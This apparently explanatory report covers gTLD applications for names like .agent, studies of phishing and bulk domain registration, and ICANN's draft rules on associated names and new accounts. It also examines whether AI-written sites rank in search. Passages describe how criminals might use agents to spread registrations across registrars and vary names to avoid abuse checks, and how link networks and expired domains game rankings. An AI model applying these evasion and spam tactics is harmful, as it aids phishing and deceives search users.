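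OpenAI's 15 bids would have cost about $3.4 million at the standard fee of $227,000 each. Some are for its own names, such as .openai and .chatgpt, and others for general terms, such as .agent, .agi and .model. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* lists 18 bids by Meta. The Week reported 21, possibly because CircleID left out the fallback endings that applicants could name. Anthropic applied only for .anthropic and .claude. Companies that specialise in domain names made far more bids. Link Freedom Group alone made 158, worth about $36 million in fees.

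The most contested ending was .agent. ICANN's list of 7 October contained 13 applications for it, although The Week reported ten. The current figure may be lower, because applicants switched 152 applications to their fallback endings later that month. CaptainDNS did not recount .agent when ICANN published its updated list in November.

None of the known bidders is an AI system. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* identifies nine of the 13, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, an entity that lists Alibaba Cloud as its website, and several established registries. An AI system acting for itself would have difficulty joining them because it would need money for the fee, an organisation that could pass ICANN's background screening, and an approved technical operator.

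It might also need much more money. ICANN bans private deals between competing applicants in this round, so rivals who can't resolve the contest through its procedures go to an ICANN auction. BTC-ECHO reports that Google paid about $25 million for .app in 2015, and the winning bid for .web in 2016 was $135 million. According to Murphy, one newcomer says it has arranged to borrow $10 million in case its application for .factory goes to auction.

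An applicant that represents a community can avoid the auction by scoring at least 12 out of 16 points in a special evaluation. Agent Community wants to win .agent this way. Its *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* argues that whoever runs the domain decides who gets names, and that a single company's rules would gradually come to serve its own interests. The group is itself a bidder, but the concern is reasonable. If OpenAI or Google won .agent, it could set the prices and might favour agents built on its own models. It would gain no power over names under .com or any other ending, which developers could keep using.

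Winning applicants will not be selling names soon. Objections are open until 16 March 2027, and TechRadar's *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?* (2026) gives late 2027 as the earliest likely date for the first new domains.

A company called Headless Domains already sells names ending in .agent. It opened registration to the public in 2026, after a period for trademark owners that ended on 27 April. Headless Domains' *agent Launches Today* says that agents can register and renew these names by themselves. But the names belong to Handshake, a blockchain-based naming system outside the DNS that ICANN coordinates. Most browsers can't open them without extra software, so they are of little use for attracting ordinary customers. If ICANN later approves its own .agent, two buyers could hold the same name, and nearly everyone who typed it would reach the one in the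 DNS.

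## Would AI agents increase abusive bulk registration, and can rules limit it?

AI agents could let more people register abusive names in bulk, but no published count seems to show that this has happened yet. The gangs behind the largest campaigns already had software that registers names by the thousand, so an agent helps them little. Rules could raise their costs, though some criminals will move to where the rules are weaker. ICANN is working on two sets of rules, and neither is in force.

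Bulk registration means registering many domain names at once or within hours, usually with software. It is often innocent. ICANN uses the term "DNS abuse" for malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a false site) and spam that delivers any of these. Phishers need a steady supply of names because each one loses most of its value once it appears on a blocklist, a list of bad names that email services and internet providers use to protect customers.

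### What attracts phishers to a registrar

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2024), a project coordinated by ICANN, examined why phishers choose some registrars and top-level domains over others. It started with 534,000 web addresses listed on three phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. These addresses used 108,000 domain names, some of which belonged to legitimate owners whose sites had been hacked.

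To find the names that phishers had registered themselves, the researchers kept only those that appeared on a blocklist within 90 days of registration and that a registrar or registry suspended within a month of listing. About 28,000 names met both criteria. The researchers had price and service data for 14,474 of them, across 31 registrars.

They also collected 73 facts about what registrars offer and check, partly by posing as customers. They entered malformed contact details and tried to put names such as facebook-login-page in the shopping basket. Every registrar rejected an email address without an @ sign, but only two refused the names containing brands. One registrar's automatic suggestion tool described facebook-login-page.company as suitable for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

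The researchers then built two statistical models. The count model estimates how many malicious names to expect for each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and top-level domain. It is a negative binomial regression, which suits counts where a few cases have very high totals:

log(expected number of malicious names) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, such as the price or the presence of an API, and each b is its estimated coefficient. Because the left side is a logarithm, adding one unit of a feature multiplies the expected number by e^b. The coefficient for an API is 1.61, and e^1.61 is about 5, so a combination with an API had about five times as many malicious names as one without, if the other features in the model were the same.

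The comparison model adds about 15,400 names with no sign of abuse and estimates the odds that a given name is malicious. It shows whether a feature attracts phishers more than it attracts honest customers.

| Feature | Count model: malicious names | Comparison model: odds that a name is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Price lower by $1 | About 7% more | No clear difference |
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more | 1.3% higher |
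| API for registering names or opening accounts | About 400% more | No clear difference |
| Free DNS service | 205% more | No clear difference |
| Free web hosting | 88% more | No clear difference |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 30% more | No clear difference |
| Bank transfer accepted | 74% fewer | No clear difference |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer | No clear difference |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer | 19% lower |
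| Free security certificate | 81% fewer | No clear difference |

The 49% figure in the study's results is for discounts, although the abstract links it to a lower registration fee. The regular price has a much weaker association with abuse.

The API result matters most for agents, and it looks less alarming in the comparison model. In that model, an API is associated with about 13% higher odds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% lower to 38% higher. Phishers register many names where an API is available, and honest customers may well do the same.

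### Why the API result doesn't prove that APIs cause abuse

The count model does not account for registrar size, so it does not show that closing an API would remove four-fifths of a registrar's phishing. If large registrars are more likely to offer APIs, registrars with APIs will have more malicious names simply because they sell more names of every kind.

The result for certificates is another reason for caution. Registrars that gave certificates away had 81% fewer malicious names, even though a certificate makes a phishing site look more convincing. These registrars probably differ from the rest in some way that the model doesn't capture. A less likely explanation is that phishers dislike the public logs that list new certificates, since they could hardly avoid those logs by getting a certificate elsewhere.

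The researchers also counted only names suspended within a month, so they would have missed most phishing at a registrar that ignores complaints. This weakens one of their more surprising findings, that suspension speed had almost no association with the number of malicious names. Their suggested explanation, that even a short-lived phishing site can collect enough passwords to pay for itself, is plausible, but phishers may still prefer registrars that never act.

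GoDaddy's API was open to everyone during the study, but the company later limited some functions to customers with a minimum number of domains or a paid subscription. Comparing abuse at GoDaddy before and after that change would be better evidence, because it would help separate the effect of the API from everything else about the company.

Nosyk and colleagues cite an older example from China. The .cn registry tightened its requirements for registrants and raised its minimum price from about $0.15 to $10. Spammers then switched to other top-level domains. The registry solved its own problem, but total spam may have fallen much less than spam from .cn domains.

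Phishers at the time preferred other registrars to the ones that now try to attract AI agents. Cloudflare had 203 of the 14,474 malicious names, or 1.4%, while NameSilo had 40%. Nearly half of the names cost $2 or less. Cloudflare sells .com names at cost, for about $11, so it has little room to offer the discounts that phishers seem to like. A criminal who wants an agent to register thousands of names would probably have it use a cheaper registrar's ordinary API.

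### How often abusive names arrive together

ICANN's technology office published *Associated Domain Analysis Using Public Data* (OCTO-044), a study of linked registrations, on 6 October 2026. Its researchers took the newly registered generic names that appeared on six blocklists between 24 and 30 September 2025, about 4,000 a day, and looked for other names that the same people had probably registered. They found at least one for 56.4% of the reported names, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*.

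The researchers had no access to customer accounts or payments, so they had to infer the links from public records. OSIR's *ICANN* (2026) lists the three methods they used:

| Method | What the linked names have in common | Share of reported names with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Batch registration | Same registrar and name servers, registered within seconds | 16.1% |
| Bulk registration | Same registrar and name servers, registered within hours | 32.6% |
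| Bulk resolution | Same numerical address and name servers, first in use within hours | 17.6% |

The shares add up to more than 56.4% because two methods can find links for the same name.

Timing and name servers alone would link many unrelated customers' domains, since a large registrar may sell several names in the same second and give them all its own name servers. The researchers therefore also compared the names themselves. Slides from the same project, ICANN's *Associated Domain Discovery*, illustrate related groups with names such as parcels1, parcels2 and parcels3, or coinswapf and coinswapk.

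A single campaign can distort the averages. The batch method found an average of 2.32 further names, not yet on any blocklist, for each reported one. But Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden* explains that many of these came from one campaign that generated random-looking names of six letters and digits, sometimes more than 6,000 in a batch. Without that campaign, the figure fell from 2.53 to 1.54 for names on commercial blocklists and from 4.39 to 0.99 for names on free ones.

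The methods were also slow. They would have caught only 4.6% of the reported names before the blocklists did, mainly because many registries sent ICANN their data once a week. The researchers estimate that the share would have been 10% with data no more than 30 minutes old. The latest registry contract requires registries to send data at least daily, which should help a little.

This sample is a baseline from before agents could easily buy names, so it doesn't show what agents do. It is about seven months older than the interfaces that Cloudflare and Stripe released in April 2026. Name.com already sold names to agents in September 2025, but public records don't show whether an agent placed an order.

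Even a repeat of the study might be hard to interpret. The share of abusive names with a visible link should rise if agents let more amateurs register names in bulk, but it should fall if criminals use agents to make their registrations look unrelated, even if the total amount of abuse has grown.

### Counting abusive names

We can't tell whether agents are adding to the abuse without knowing how much there is, and published counts differ enormously. ICANN's figure of 4,000 a day is the lowest of four recent counts.

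Another figure comes from a study that counted names flagged by at least five scanners on VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many security tools. It found about 1.5 million in the first five months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The assembly line behind 1.5 million malicious domains* (2026). An even higher figure comes from *Cybercriminals are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand*, by Aaron and a co-author at Interisle, which reports that blocklists had flagged 8.5 million of the 85 million generic names registered in 2025.

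| Source | What it counts | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN | New generic names reaching six blocklists, one week in September 2025 | About 4,000 |
| Help Net Security | Names that at least five scanners flagged, January to May 2026 | About 10,000 |
| Interisle | Generic names registered in 2025 and blocklisted since | About 23,000 |
| WhoisXML API | New names it classed as potentially malicious, third quarter of 2026 | About 89,000 |

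The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, but the real level of abuse probably didn't change nearly that much in a year. The sources use different lists and definitions. For example, ICANN's researchers counted only phishing, malware and botnets, and only names that were still new when they were listed.

Interisle projects that criminals registered 16.8 million generic domain names in 2025, or 20% of the total. To the names already on blocklists, the projection adds names that will probably be flagged later and names that seem to belong to the same buyers. In three top-level domains, Interisle's own checks found 38% to 63% more names than the blocklists had.

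The i2Coalition, a trade association for domain and internet infrastructure companies, disputes what such figures mean. Its executive director, Christian Dawson, argues in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* that a blocklist entry describes a name's reputation, and that a registrar needs stronger evidence to justify suspending the name. On this view, adding more blocklists raises the count but doesn't show how many names a registrar should have suspended.

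In *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, Aaron replies that blocklists usually miss abuse and seldom exaggerate it. Security companies use them to protect billions of people and would lose customers if they blocked too many honest sites. Some of the i2Coalition's own members produce blocklists. He also denies saying that registrars should suspend every listed name automatically.

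Interisle has good evidence that blocklists miss many abusive names. The FBI published a large list of names belonging to FUNNULL, a criminal organisation under United States sanctions, and only 57% of them ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitored. This doesn't show how many harmless names the lists include, which is closer to Dawson's concern. Blocklist data is probably good enough to follow a trend, provided the lists stay the same, but it is a poor basis for judging how many names a particular registrar wrongly left online.

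### What ties AI to the abuse?

There is little direct evidence, because none of these counts records whether a person, a script or an agent placed the order. The VirusTotal study comes closest in time, since it runs past the April 2026 releases that opened Cloudflare's and Stripe's systems to agents. January had the most malicious names and the later months were similar, so there was no visible jump at the time of the releases. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because malicious names were typically about two months old when VirusTotal first flagged them, and many of those registered in April or May would not have appeared until the summer.

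The largest campaigns also show that criminals needed little help. Aaron describes one malware operation that registered at least 350,000 names under .bond at a single registrar in 2025. Even at $1 each, the names would have cost $350,000, and paying somebody to write a registration script would have added little to that. The names in ICANN's examples don't look like a language model wrote them either. A few lines of code can add a number to "parcels" or string together six random characters.

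AI can help a phisher in other ways, such as writing messages, copying a bank's website and thinking of convincing names. Better messages and copied websites would mainly increase the number of people each name deceives. Suppose a name costs $8 but would earn a phisher only $5 on average, so he doesn't buy it. If better messages raise the expected earnings to $10, the name becomes worth buying. AI could therefore increase abusive registration even if no agent registers a name, and registration data alone would not be enough to identify the cause.

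The predictions are much stronger than the measurements justify. For example, the Brand Registry Group and 101domain expect agents to register lookalike names but give no count. Aaron cites an estimate by the security company Infoblox that about 25% of new names are malicious, but that figure covers abuse in general and doesn't show how much of it involves AI.

Registrars could fill much of this gap. OSIR, for example, says it keeps an audit trail of orders placed through its API, its command-line tool or an agent. If registrars published the shares of agent-ordered names and other names that were later blocklisted, it would be much clearer whether agents attract more abuse.

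### Checking the rest of a phisher's names

In a letter to a member of the ICANN community, Hedlund (2023) wrote on ICANN's behalf that its agreements and policies contained no requirements or limits on registering names in bulk, and that its compliance department didn't track the practice. Registrars must act when they receive good evidence of abuse, but only against the reported name. A phisher who loses one of 500 names can keep using each of the others until somebody reports it.

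The GNSO (Generic Names Supporting Organization), which makes ICANN's policy for generic top-level domains, now wants to change this. *ICANN looking at new bulk reg rules* (Murphy, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a small team of GNSO volunteers reviewed dozens of ideas and chose three, all about the bulk registration of abusive names. The GNSO's council voted on 11 December 2025 to pursue two of them as formal policy.

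The more advanced proposal would make registrars check associated names. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out how this would work:

1. A registrar obtains evidence, from a report or its own monitoring, that a customer is using a name for DNS abuse. Names that attackers have hijacked from honest owners don't count.
2. The registrar promptly looks for associated names, using information it already has. It may consider whether the names share an account, follow the same naming pattern or use the same name servers.
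3. It investigates whether those names are also involved in abuse.
4. It decides what to do about each name and keeps records that ICANN can inspect.

A registrar is well placed to do this because it can see account and payment data that ICANN's researchers lacked. If one account holds the domains parcels1 to parcels500 and the first turns out to be a phishing site, the registrar can examine the rest the same day.

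The main weakness is that each registrar would check only its own customers. If a gang spread 500 names evenly across 20 registrars, each discovery would expose only about 25 of them. Spreading names this way used to require code for 20 different APIs or a lot of manual work. An agent could make it much easier, and could also invent a separate business for each account, vary the names and space out the orders. Criminals may therefore gain more from using agents to avoid these checks than from using them to buy names faster.

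Registrars have no fixed deadline for a check. Some members of the working group wanted a precise limit, but the group decided that the meaning of "promptly" should depend on the circumstances. This lets registrars take the time they need for complicated cases, though slow registrars can use the same flexibility to excuse delays.

The public had 40 days to comment. CircleID reports that participants urged the group to distinguish evidence that justifies an investigation from evidence that justifies action against a name. The group will now revise its proposals and send a final report to the GNSO's council, and then ICANN's board has to approve it. ICANN would review the results two years after the policy takes effect.

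### Limits on new accounts

The other proposal would address bulk registration directly by requiring safeguards before a customer gets unrestricted access to a registrar's API. CleanDNS, a company that helps registrars deal with abuse, supports extra checks for new or untrusted accounts, with separate treatment for wholesale buyers so that the rules don't disrupt legitimate trade.

The draft charter is technology-neutral, so an agent would face the same limits as a script. This is sensible because a registrar often can't tell the two apart, and a rule aimed at agents would only encourage people to disguise their agents.

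How well such limits work will depend on how hard it is to open another account. If each new account could register only ten names in its first month, a batch of 6,000 names would require 600 accounts. Opening that many would be hard if each needed a different payment card and a verified phone number, but easy if each needed only an email address. When the INFERMAL study was done, four of the 31 registrars let software open accounts automatically, which would largely defeat a per-account limit. Agents could also make the sign-up forms at the others easier to complete.

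Work on these limits will start when the GNSO's council decides it has the time and resources. Governments and business groups pressed for a faster timetable on associated names, partly so that work on bulk registration could begin sooner, according to CENTR's *ICANN85 abuse policy discussions expected to move at light speed*. Registrars and others resisted because they wanted a reasonable period for public comment. Murphy estimates that approval is unlikely before the end of 2027. If that is right, agents will have at least a year in which each registrar sets its own limits.

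### The cost to honest buyers

OSIR objects that legitimate automation looks much like abuse. When an agency buys 40 variations of a client's brand in one afternoon, the names are similar and share a registrar and name servers. An AI agent that registers a shortlist of names for its user would leave the same traces. The argument is sound, although OSIR has a vested interest in making it.

The 56.4% figure is the share of malicious names that have associates, so it doesn't show how likely a name with associates is to be malicious. Suppose that 10% of new names are malicious, as in Interisle's count, and that 56% of those have an associate, compared with 30% of honest names (a figure invented for this example). Out of 1,000 new names, 56 malicious ones and 270 honest ones would have associates. A registrar that suspended every name with an associate would therefore suspend about five honest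 names for every malicious one.

The proposal on associated names avoids this error, because a check begins only after there is evidence against a particular name. The Business Constituency (2026), which represents commercial internet users within ICANN, would let registrars use bulk buying and API activity to decide which cases are urgent, but not to replace that evidence.

Some honest buyers could still suffer. A company that resells names to agents may place many customers' orders through a single registrar account, and one phisher among those customers could bring the others under suspicion. The working group mentions this risk in its guidance and warns registrars not to assume that names with something in common have the same owner. Honest customers would fare better if the registrar investigated before suspending names rather than afterwards.

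Limits on new accounts would affect more people, since they apply before anyone has done anything wrong. Most registrars say the limits are unnecessary because they already vet the customers who use their APIs. They may do so now, but many did not at the time of the INFERMAL study. Sixteen of the 31 registrars offered a free API without requiring a reseller account or a paid subscription, and 12 let software register names automatically. A common minimum standard would add little work for careful registrars and make it harder for phishers to find a careless one.

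### Identity checks and European law

The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires verification of at least one way of contacting the registrant, as Nosyk and colleagues note. This resembles ICANN's existing contact check and has the same weakness.

The INFERMAL results offer modest support for such a requirement. Registrars that checked an email address or phone number before purchase had 70% fewer malicious names, but the model comparing phishers with honest customers found no clear difference. Restrictions on who may register had a clear effect in both models. These restrictions include requiring an identity document, a local address or membership of a profession. The researchers combined them into a single measure, so the results don't show which ones work.

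Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registrar demanded proof of identity, some phishers would steal identities and others would break into legitimate websites. Both take more effort than buying a $2 name, so abuse would probably fall, but some of the harm would shift to the people whose identities and websites the criminals used.

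## Can AI agents push their own websites up search rankings?

An AI agent can get large numbers of pages into Google's results, but pages on a new domain tend not to stay where people will see them. Text is now almost free to produce, for the agent and its competitors. Links from respected sites are still hard to get, and in a 16-month experiment, AI-written pages on new domains without such links attracted very few visitors. Some site owners reuse old domains or build networks of sites that link to their pages. Google's rules forbid this, but some of these owners probably make money before Google acts.

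### How a search engine chooses pages

A search engine finds pages with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages. The crawler follows links from pages it has already downloaded and reads lists of addresses that site owners submit. The search engine then adds some of these pages to its index, a database of web pages. When somebody types a query, it searches the index and ranks the matching pages. An indexed page that ranks 300th gets almost no readers.

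Google combines many signals to rank pages and does not publish their weights. The best-known signal is PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, describe the score as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a site. In its original form:

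score of a site = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × (sum of the shares it receives from sites that link to it)

N is the number of sites, and d, usually 0.85, is the chance that the random visitor follows a link instead of jumping to a random site. Each site divides its score equally among the sites it links to.

A new site with no incoming links has the minimum score, (1 − d) ÷ N. If somebody creates 1,000 such sites and each links only to one target, the target's score rises to 851 times the minimum. Under the original formula, people can therefore raise a site's score by creating fake sites that link to it, so search engines have had to look for other signs that links are genuine.

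### What an agent makes cheaper

The largest saving is on text. In *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite, an agency that helps companies appear in search results, puts the cost of human writing at hundreds of dollars an article. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) had language models write new text for about 17,600 web pages on a budget of $300, or roughly two cents a page. Those pages involved no research or fact-checking, so the saving on an article that needed both would be smaller, but still large.

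Links are harder to get. An agent can email thousands of site owners to ask for one at almost no cost, but each owner still has to agree. The agent could instead create its own sites to link from. At the November 2026 price, 1,000 .com names would cost $11,170 a year.

An agent can't make a domain older, but the advantage of an old domain probably comes mostly from the links and reputation it has collected. The quickest way to get those is to buy an expired name. As with other desirable names, the price depends on what rival bidders will pay.

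Google also uses records of which results people click when ranking pages, according to an executive's 2023 testimony in the United States government's antitrust case. Software could fake clicks long before AI agents existed. An agent may imitate a human visitor more convincingly, but it is unclear how much that reduces the cost of fooling Google.

### Search spam and Google's rules

Search spam means pages or links made mainly to raise a site's position in search results. AI helps most with mass-producing pages. A site with 10,000 pages on rarely searched questions needs only a few visits to each, but building one was unprofitable when each page cost hundreds of dollars.

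Google banned what it calls scaled content abuse in March 2024, and announced the ban in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, together with rules on expired domains and site reputation. *SlopShape* (2026) quotes the ban as covering pages "generated for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users", whether people or software wrote them. A Google spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) that not all content made with AI counts as spam. Judging pages by their purpose rather than by who wrote them is practical as well as principled, because software cannot reliably recognise AI text that someone has reworded.

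An older Google rule matters more to an agent that registers names in bulk. It prohibits "doorway" sites, which include sets of domains created to capture more searches, with only slight differences in their addresses and home pages. If an agent put copies of one shop on 500 domains, Google could use this rule to remove all of them from its search results.

Some people build networks of linking sites to try to make other sites look more reputable. Researchers He and Govindan found 32 almost identical AI-written sites on subjects such as jewellery and science. The sites carried no advertisements, but all linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links. Google treats links bought to improve rankings as spam. Such networks also leave traces, and the researchers identified this one because its sites ran the same unusual code.

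A buyer of an expired domain name hopes to inherit the links other sites made to the previous owner's site. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic articles on topics from weather to tattoos. Google calls this expired domain abuse if the buyer's main purpose is to manipulate rankings with content of little value.

A publisher can also borrow the reputation of a site that is still active. Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* gives the example of payday loan reviews that an outside company places on a trusted educational website. Google began enforcing its rule against this in May 2024. Moving such material to a new domain with no established reputation gives up the borrowed reputation, but Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) tells site owners that doing so is far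 less likely to cause a problem.

Google enforces these rules through automated systems and manual penalties. It also releases "spam updates", which are notable improvements to the automated systems. Google's public list shows one in 2025 and four in 2026 up to 11 November:

| Start of spam update | Time to complete |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 26 days, 15 hours |
| 24 March 2026 | 19 hours, 30 minutes |
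| 24 June 2026 | 2 days, 1 hour |
| 18 August 2026 | 2 days, 16 hours |
| 24 September 2026 | 13 days, 16 hours |

Google described the March release as "a normal spam update", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). Search Engine Journal reported that the August update added no new types of spam policy. The updates have become more frequent, but Google's list does not show how many sites each one demoted, so we can't tell from it whether enforcement is keeping up with the spam.

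### How many AI-written pages reach the top?

Two studies by the agency Graphite suggest that AI-written articles make up a smaller share of top Google results than of new articles online. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that about half of newly published articles have been mainly AI-written since early 2025. The other study collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It found that 14% of the articles on those pages were AI-written, as were 7% of the articles ranked first.

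The 50% figure covers new articles, while search results also include articles from before ChatGPT existed, so comparing the two doesn't show that Google filters out most AI writing. A fairer comparison would use all the pages on the web, old and new.

Visokay and colleagues provide such a figure. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for detector errors. About 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, it would have been about 14% in June 2025, the same share that Graphite found in Google results. The comparison is rough because Visokay and colleagues included every language and counted pages that AI had only edited. Even so, it suggests that much of the gap between 50% and 14% reflects the age of the pages.

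Detector errors also affect the comparison. Graphite measured these rates:

| Detector | Human articles it flags as AI | AI articles it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surfer | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Pangram | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Copyleaks | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The study of search results used Surfer, which has the highest rate of false alarms. The standard correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

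If Surfer's error rates hold for these articles, the share of AI-written articles falls from 14% to about 10% overall, and from 7% to about 3% among first-place results. AI-written articles in the search results were therefore much less likely than human-written ones to rank first. Graphite also compared one AI-written and one human-written article for the same search terms, and the human-written one tended to rank higher.

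More recent data shows a smaller gap. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) examined about 150,000 pages from Google's top ten results in June 2026. Pages with at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of first-place results and 11.7% of tenth-place results. In a separate sample, Google had indexed at least 40% of such pages and 49% of pages with little AI text. Pages with mostly human text appeared in people's search results two to three times as often as mostly AI pages.

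Law works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software and supplied the detector. He gives no error rates for the detector. He thinks AI pages do worse mainly because they are often repetitive or inaccurate, but notes that they may also be on newer, weaker sites. His data can't separate these explanations. An earlier Ahrefs study found practically no correlation between AI text and ranking, according to Search Engine Journal.

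Microsoft's Bing seems even less selective. He and Govindan classified 18,169 sites from its results for 10,000 how-to searches in 2025 and found that 13.6% consisted mostly of AI text. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others. At least one of them appeared in the top ten for 44% of the searches.

The Bing figures are probably too low because the researchers used an open detector that missed newer AI-written sites in tests. Their method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites and missed 1.5% of sites written by older models. But it missed all 67 test sites generated by the website builder Wix in September 2026, and every test site written by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector still recognised the new Wix text, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the open one.

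Counts of AI content farms, sites that mass-produce AI-written news to earn advertising money or spread propaganda, are much smaller. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, listed 3,006 in March 2026. The Decoder reports that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. The list covers a narrow category, but a study by He and Govindan found almost 11,000 sites made up mostly of AI text in its samples alone, including those of many ordinary businesses such as plumbers.

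### Twenty new websites over 16 months

These surveys only show which pages are in the results at a given time. SE Ranking, another seller of search marketing software, followed a set of AI-written sites from their launch. In November 2024 its staff set up 20 new domains on different subjects and published 100 unedited AI articles on each. They chose questions with little competition, added no links and then left the sites alone. Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* describes what happened:

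| Time since launch | Appearances in Google results | Visits from Google |
|---|---|---|
| 36 days | 122,102 | 244 |
| About 2.5 months | 526,624 | 782 |
| 6 months | 706,328 | 1,062 |
| 16 months | 1,092,079 | 1,381 |

Google indexed 71% of the articles within 36 days, and 28% of the pages that ranked were in the top 100. After about three months, only 3% of pages were still in the top 100. The share recovered to 20% after the August 2025 spam update, perhaps because the update removed worse sites that had ranked above them. But visits stayed low, and the average article received fewer than one visit over the whole period.

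The experiment had no human-written articles for comparison, so it doesn't show that Google penalised AI text. New sites without links might have declined in the same way if people had written the articles. Still, 2,000 articles on new domains were not enough to win an audience.

The same company had more success on its own established blog. According to *How AI-generated content performs in search* (Khromova, 2026), staff edited and published six AI drafts there. By July 2025, these articles had received over 2,300 visits, and three ranked in Google's top ten. They averaged nearly 400 visits each, more than 500 times the average on the new domains. One article brought in most of the visits, and editing and the choice of topics must explain some of the difference, but Khromova acknowledges that the blog's established reputation may have helped.

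### When everyone has unlimited text

A ranking compares sites with one another, so an improvement that every site makes doesn't change the order. A bakery that publishes 200 competent articles about bread may overtake its rivals, but if they all do the same, Google has to rank them on other grounds. The advantage should then go to sites with things that AI can't easily supply, such as a good reputation, links from real people, original information and money for advertising.

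SE Ranking's two experiments fit this argument, and so does the behaviour of people who run AI-written sites. Among such sites in Bing's results, He and Govindan found that two-thirds had domains that existed before 2023. About a third of these older domains had been unused, parked or inactive before the AI text appeared, compared with about 6% of older domains with other content. If text alone were enough, the people running these sites would have less reason to prefer old domains. Some buyers may simply have liked the name, but the difference is large.

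The distribution of AI text supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages in the group of domains with the highest PageRank, a score based on links from other sites, and on 27.5% in the group with the lowest. The gap hardly changed when they adjusted for language, page length and top-level domain. This doesn't prove that reputation protects the leading sites, since organisations with good reputations may just be more reluctant to use AI.

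Established sites can also use AI-written text, and they have more to gain from it. Some of the AI-written sites in Bing's results were older sites that had switched to AI text. The typical one added 2.3 times as many pages after ChatGPT's release as before, while comparable sites without much AI text added fewer than before. An agent with a new domain therefore competes with sites that have both AI-written text and links from other sites.

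However, text still makes a difference when few pages answer a question, which is why SE Ranking's new sites got any visitors. Some of the scarce things can also be faked. For example, He and Govindan describe a group of 18 sites, each of which credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Original information is harder to fake because somebody has to test the oven or visit the hotel, but a search engine may not be able to detect whether anyone did.

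Anyone with money can avoid the ranking problem by buying an advertisement above the ordinary results. But advertisers bid against each other for those places, so competing agents would bid away most of the profit, as they would in an auction for a domain name.

### Profit before removal

The best reason to doubt that scarcity will keep AI-written sites out is that a site doesn't need to rank for long if it costs almost nothing. Law mentions consultants' examples of sites that gained a lot of traffic from mass-produced AI pages and lost it a few months later, though the owners may have been satisfied with what they got in that time.

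SE Ranking's figures allow a rough estimate of whether a site like those in the experiment would make money. If hosting were free, the site would cost about $13 ($11.17 for a .com name and $2 for 100 articles). It would receive about 39 visits from Google in its first two and a half months, so each visit would have to earn about 34 cents for the site to break even. If advertisements paid an assumed one cent a visit, the site would lose nearly all of the $13. If one visitor in 100 bought something that earned the site a $40 commission, each visit would be worth 40 cents on average and the site would make a profit of about $2.

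Based on these numbers, the owner would need thousands of sites to earn a modest income, and each extra site would make the pattern easier for Google to spot. The owner might earn more by finding a few subjects that attract far more visitors than average. Fraud could also be more profitable than honest sales, because it may bring in hundreds of dollars from a single victim.

AI-written sites seem to depend on passing visitors. He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1% of them, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and email newsletter tools were similarly rare. But some of these businesses look more likely to last. The 18 sites with invented authors share one account with AdSense, Google's advertising programme, and have published more than 290,000 articles in total. At two cents an article, the text would have cost about $5,800. The shared account is also a weakness, since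 Google could stop paying all 18 sites at once.

Google does take time to detect spam, but the delay is shorter than the gaps between its spam updates suggest. Seven months passed between the updates of August 2025 and March 2026, long enough for a short-lived site to appear and disappear. But SE Ranking's pages lost their positions around February 2025, when Google listed no updates of any kind, so its everyday ranking systems apparently demoted them.

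### Who runs these campaigns?

None of these studies documents an agent planning and running a campaign by itself. SE Ranking's staff bought the domains and chose the subjects and search terms, and AI wrote the articles. The study by He and Govindan could identify many AI-written sites with the same owner, but public pages don't reveal whether a person or an agent chose the topics, so its method would not have recognised an autonomous campaign.

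An agent can already buy a domain name and publish a site with little help, and it could write the articles too. It could also check every day which pages attract visitors, write more like them and abandon the rest, which SE Ranking deliberately did not do. That might bring in more visits during the first few months. It would not bring links from people who had found the site useful, and a rival's agent could make the same adjustments.

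## Can AI assistants be steered towards particular websites and sellers?

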